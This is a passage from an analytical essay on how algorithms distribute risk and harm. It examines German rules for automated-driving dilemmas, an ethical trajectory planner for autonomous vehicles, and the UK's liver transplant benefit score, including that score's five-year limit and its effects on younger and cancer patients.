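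The faster car may still be the right choice. For a rider with 40 years left to live, the additional risk shortens life by about 10½ minutes on average. Driving at 80 per cent of the limit makes a journey a quarter longer, so on any trip that takes more than about 42 minutes at full speed, the delay is greater than the expected loss of life. A rider who fully accounted for the risk could still prefer to go faster. The manufacturer could defend the faster policy on those grounds, provided it admitted that the policy would cause about 500 extra deaths. It would still have to justify the risk to pedestrians, whom the example leaves out and who don't get the time saved.

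### Germany's rules on victims

A government that licenses such a fleet has to decide which trades between victims the software may make. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister, with the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio in the chair, published 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving*. Several of them deal with this question:

- The state should license automated driving only if it promises to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks.
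- Programming cars in general to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable.
- When an accident is unavoidable, the software must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It must not offset victims against one another, and the people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

The permission to reduce the number of injuries seems to conflict with the ban on offsetting victims. The commission's explanation is that programmers make their choice before anyone knows who will be in an accident. If their software reduces the risk to every road user equally, it was at that time also in the interests of the person who is later hurt. The commission compares this with vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

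This is an ex ante justification, and the commission limits it. The commission does not accept that a car may kill one person to save several others, because nobody has a duty to be sacrificed for other people. The German constitutional court took a similar position in 2006, when it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Saving as many people as possible may be reasonable when several are already in immediate danger and the car can't save them all, but the commission's members did not fully agree on this.

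The distinction between general programming and a trade between victims is hard to maintain for software. A human driver may decide to swerve at the last moment, but a car that swerves towards the smaller group is following a rule written long before. That rule is part of the car's general programming, yet it trades some victims for others when the car carries it out. Frick's test for policies with several stages would apply when the car follows the rule as well as when an engineer writes it.

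The condition that everyone's risk should fall equally also looks too strict. Waymo reports that its fleet has reduced injury crashes by different amounts for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Forbidding the fleet for that reason would be odd when all three groups are safer. Requiring that nobody's risk rises would fit the commission's reasoning better.

Germany put some of these rules into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. A car that drives without a human ready to take over must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, and must give human life priority over other interests. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The statute doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims, so it is unclear how far a car may take into account the number of people at risk.

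### Sharing out the risk on each manoeuvre

Driving decisions usually distribute risk among people rather than determine who will certainly be harmed. For example, the way a car passes a cyclist affects the risk to the cyclist, the car's passengers and oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built software that explicitly decides how to distribute this risk, described in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023).

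The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it predicts how other road users may move and estimates the probability of a collision with each of them. It also estimates how badly a collision would hurt the people involved, using such facts as the speed and angle of impact and whether they are in a car or on foot. Multiplying probability by harm gives each person's risk. The planner then combines five principles:

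- **Overall risk:** prefer paths with a lower total.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** pay special attention to the person in the worst position.
- **Equal treatment:** prefer smaller differences between people's risks.
- **Responsibility:** take account of who created the danger.
- **Maximum acceptable risk:** avoid paths that put anyone above a set limit, if there is an alternative.

The principles can disagree. Suppose a car has three ways to pass a cyclist, with these invented risks in millionths of a death:

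| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Move towards the middle | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Move out late and fast | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Minimising total risk favours passing close. Prioritising the worst-off person favours the middle path, which carries slightly more total risk. Equalising risk favours the last path, so a planner that gave equality enough weight would choose it even though it is worse for all three people than the middle one. Somebody has to set these weights, and they matter as much as the list of principles.

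Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Compared with a version that considered only the car's occupants, it lowered the risk to other road users and raised the risk to the occupants. The principles should produce this result, and the test shows that a car can apply them in ordinary traffic as well as in rare dilemmas. But the simulated risks are the planner's own estimates, and no one has yet shown that the method reduces injuries in a fleet on real roads.

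*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, a 2023 follow-up by Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues, proposes setting the risk limit by weighing risk against the benefits of mobility, as regulators do when they approve medicines. This seems more promising than seeking a level of risk that is acceptable in itself, because a limit on each manoeuvre has the same weakness as ignoring each rider's small risk. If a fleet carries out a billion manoeuvres a year and each one exposes somebody to a one in a million chance of death, about 1,000 people will die each year, even though every manoeuvre may be within the limit. If the people exposed to the maximum risk are usually cyclists, most of the dead will be cyclists, even though the planner applied the same rules to everyone in each scene. A regulator would need to check the yearly deaths in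 each group of road users as well as the risk on each path.

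## The algorithm that allocates livers in the United Kingdom

A donated liver given to one patient is usually lost to everyone else who needs it, whereas a driverless fleet may make every group of road users safer at once. About 700 people in the United Kingdom are waiting for a liver, and 69 died waiting in a single year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Since 2018 a national algorithm has ranked many of these patients by how much longer they would live with the liver on offer, but it counts only the first five years, which works against younger patients.

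### From hospital choice to a national score

Each transplant centre in the United Kingdom used to receive livers in proportion to its share of new patients and choose who got them (NHS England, 2017). Most centres put the sickest patients first, using a severity score based on blood tests.

In 2013 a working group began looking for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy of the public body that runs organ donation, sets out what the group recommended:

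Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Statistical models make both predictions from 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and the size of any tumour, and 6 about the donor. When a liver becomes available, a computer ranks the patients of suitable weight and blood group, and the one with the highest score gets the offer. If her surgeon declines it, the offer passes to the next patient.

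The score allocates only some livers. "Super-urgent" patients come first, in the order they joined the list. Livers from donors who died because their circulation stopped still go to centres, which choose the recipient. Of the livers that reach ordinary adult patients, a random draw sets aside 10 per cent for people with "variant syndromes", which the British Liver Trust describes as other liver problems that require a transplant but have lower priority. These patients receive offers by waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, counts 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. About 2,400 of them went to a named patient whom the score had selected.

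### The five-year limit

If T is the number of years a patient lives, the score is in effect

average of min(T, 5) with the liver − average of min(T, 5) without a transplant

so any year after the fifth adds nothing. Suppose three patients could use the same liver, and we know exactly how long each would live:

| | Amy, 30 | George, 62 | Helen, 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years without a transplant | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
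| Years with this liver | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| *Lifetime gain* | *37* | *12* | *2.5* |
| **Gain within 5 years** | **2** | **4** | **2.5** |
| Gain within 10 years | 7 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Gain within 20 years | 17 | 12 | 2.5 |

George gets the liver, although Amy would gain three times as many years. The five-year limit excludes 35 of the 37 years she would gain and 8 of his 12. Both would survive the full five years with a transplant, so the algorithm ranks them only by how soon each would die without one.

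Real scores behave in much the same way, according to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a critical essay on the scheme by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. Most groups of patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant. The score therefore depends mostly on how long they would live without one, although the designers meant it to account for both predictions.

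The designers chose five years because they could easily get data for that period but not for a longer one. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that this would understate what younger people gain. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a response signed by seven patient organisations, asks for more emphasis on later years now that more data exist.

A slightly longer limit might not help much. In the example, George still ranks first with a ten-year limit, and Amy overtakes him only when it exceeds 15 years. Real patients' survival is uncertain, so a longer limit would help younger patients more gradually, as more of the older recipients died within it.

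### Deaths on the waiting list

Before the launch, researchers simulated allocating livers by need, by survival after transplant, or by the difference between the two (the benefit rule). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit rule led to fewer deaths on the waiting list than the existing system and produced the most life-years.

The monitoring data show what happened to adults who joined the list for a non-emergency transplant. Combining the yearly counts gives these results:

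| Joined the list | Transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 – March 2017 | 67% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| March 2018 – March 2020 | 72% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| March 2020 – March 2021 | 61% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| March 2021 – September 2024 | 60% | 8.7% | 11.8% |

The two-year figures in the first and last rows leave out the most recent patients in each period.

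In the scheme's first two years, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year fell by about a third. Patients also lived longer after joining the list. The pandemic then interrupted the scheme. Since 2021, the one-year share has stayed below its old level, but the two-year share is only about one percentage point lower than before, a difference that could be due to chance.

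A comparison of different periods can't separate the score's effect from that of other changes. Defenders can fairly point out that fewer patients now get a transplant within a year, and that deaths might have risen under the old system. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally, which helps very sick patients in regions that used to receive too few.

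The scheme doesn't seem to have made transplants less successful. NHS Blood and Transplant found no significant change in survival one year after the operation (p = 0.53 for livers from brain-dead donors). This is reassuring if the score sends livers to sicker people, but one year of follow-up provides little evidence about whether those people will gain the most years.

### Younger patients and people with liver cancer

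When BBC News reported on the scheme, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Narayanan and colleagues describe a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation in which a liver specialist claimed that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who learned of the algorithm by accident. Her doctors couldn't overrule it, and she had no way to appeal.

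Research from 2024, quoted by PSC Support, modelled how age affects the score and found that some older patients who were too well to qualify for a transplant had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. This is strong evidence that the score favours older patients, but it doesn't show how many young people have died as a result.

Longer waits don't show that either. NHS Blood and Transplant tested each age group separately for changes in transplant rates over time, without comparing the young with the old. It found changes in every group except 17 to 24, which was too small for a reliable test.

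The best argument for letting younger patients wait is that many of them can survive until another liver arrives, while a sicker patient can't. But they can suffer while they wait. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, told the charities about being able to do little but nap on the sofa after two years on the list, and another, aged 27, had planned suicide if things got worse. The score measures survival, so it gives this suffering no weight. The charities want it to include quality of life, though Narayanan and colleagues warn that such adjustments can give disabled people lower priority.

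People with liver cancer faced a different problem. The score used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that, as a result, the score treated a patient with cancer as likely to survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For the first three years, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

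A reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a published reply by Raj and colleagues, who argued that younger cancer patients often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which uses American data, found that cancer patients live longer with a transplant but that patients without cancer are likely to gain more. So it isn't necessarily a mistake to give fewer livers to cancer patients, but the algorithm's prediction that cancer helps a patient survive is clearly wrong.

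NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022 to correct this. In May 2023 it also stopped taking into account whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital. When the charities responded to a formal review of the scheme in April 2025, they were still asking whether the 2022 change had worked.

The review's draft recommendations were ready for discussion at public webinars on 23 September 2025, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile-duct disease, backs the recommendations that would reduce its members' disadvantage. The policy that took effect on 3 October still used the score. Late in 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reported that its statisticians were continuing to evaluate and implement changes to the scheme.

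### Who loses depends on the default

Suppose George gets the liver. The donor died near Amy's hospital, where she is the only suitable patient, so she would have received it under the old system. A national rule that put the sickest first would have given it to Helen.

| Default | Who would have got the liver | Whom the score harms | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier allocation by centre | Amy | Amy | 37 |
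| Sickest first, nationally | Helen | Helen | 2.5 |
| No transplant | Nobody | Nobody | 0 |

George gains 12 years whichever default we choose, but the victim changes each time.

If the default is no transplant, as it was no treatment in the drug examples, a surgeon could give the liver to a friend and would count as harming none of the patients she passed over. The score measures every patient's benefit against this default, which is useful for deciding whether George should have a transplant at all, but not for deciding whether he or Amy should get *this* liver.

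If the default is to give each liver to the sickest patient, the answer also depends on how we measure sickness. If we rank patients by predicted survival without a transplant, shortest first, the patient chosen by the score is usually near the top. If we rank them by the older severity score based on blood tests, the 2024 modelling suggests that many of those who lose out are young and severely ill.

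The earlier system is the most natural default for judging the reform, but nobody knows whom each centre would have chosen, so the monitoring data give only a range for the number of people harmed. Before the change, 109 of every 1,000 people who joined the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. In the first two years after it, 71 did. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the reform prevented 38 more of these outcomes per 1,000 people than it caused. By the same bounds that apply to a drug trial, it could have caused between 0 and 71 of them. Zero is hard to believe, because sending a liver to another region leaves somebody waiting who would have received it. Some of those patients will have got a later liver in time, but probably not all.

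### Three rules for the same liver

We can also ask who *should* get the liver. The table compares the three choices by what the other two patients lose:

| Liver goes to | Total years the others lose | Largest individual loss | Total lost within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | **14.5** | **12** (George) | 6.5 |
| George | 39.5 | 37 (Amy) | **4.5** |
| Helen | 49 | 37 (Amy) | 6 |

If none of them will ever be offered another liver, adding up life-years favours Amy. But another may arrive while she can still use it. We can leave Helen aside and assume that George will die before a second liver comes unless he gets this one. If George gets this liver, he lives 13 years, and Amy lives 40 if she gets a later one and 3 if she doesn't. If Amy gets this liver, she lives 40 years and George lives one. George should therefore get it if Amy's chance of a later liver is above 25/37, or about 68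 per cent.

That happens to be the share of recent patients who received a transplant within two years. Amy has three years, which improves her odds, but the average includes the older and sicker patients whom the score favours. Any chance that George could get another liver would also strengthen the case for giving her this one. To apply the rule properly, the health service would need to know each patient's chance of a later offer and have data on survival decades after a transplant. For a 30-year-old, much of that survival data would have to be a guess.

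Beckers and colleagues' penalty for disproportionate harm to a group also favours Amy, at least over a lifetime. Suppose the three patients represent three groups of equal size, and the penalty applies when a group's average loss is more than ten years above the population's. If George's group gets the livers, each member of Amy's group loses 37 years and the population average is 13.2, so the penalty applies. If Amy's group gets them, each member of George's group loses 12 years and the population average is 4.8, so it doesn't.

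Within the five-year limit, though, each person in Amy's group loses only 2 years when George's group gets the livers, compared with an average of 1.5. Helen's group loses more. A penalty added to the present score would barely reflect the harm to the young, because the limit already excludes most of it.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest a different correction, keeping the ages of recipients close to a target that society considers fair, which would work like a cap on harm. Neither approach would have revealed the problem for cancer patients if it protected only age groups. No published figures show how many years of life each group has gained or lost because of the scheme.

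Comparing individual claims favours Amy if a claim depends on how much a person stands to lose. She would also die at 33, much younger than the others. But if the person who will die soonest has the strongest claim, Helen should get the liver, even though it would give her only two and a half more years. The scheme already does something like this for super-urgent patients, who go ahead of everyone else whatever their score.

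On an ex ante view, Amy's claim also weakens as her chance of a later liver rises. If George is the only other candidate, her claim becomes weaker than his at the same 68 per cent as before. With two candidates and one liver, only one person loses out under either choice, so adding up losses gives the same answer as comparing them person by person.

Rules for aggregating harm can give different answers when surgeons can split a liver between two people. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's policy, if part of a suitable liver can go to a child, surgeons must split it even if an adult needs the whole organ. The rest can go to another adult. If the child and both adults would otherwise die, adding up life-years will usually favour splitting the liver to save two of them. Taurek would not see the numbers alone as a reason to save two rather than one, while Scanlon could let the second recipient break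 the tie in favour of splitting.

Judging such claims requires knowing what each patient would lose, but the models predict only average survival for people with similar records. Some losses also have little to do with survival. One patient with a variant syndrome told the charities that constant itching made sleep almost impossible, and waited two years for the transplant that ended it. The score does not count this kind of suffering, and the patient had a chance only because the scheme reserves some livers for people it ranks by waiting time.
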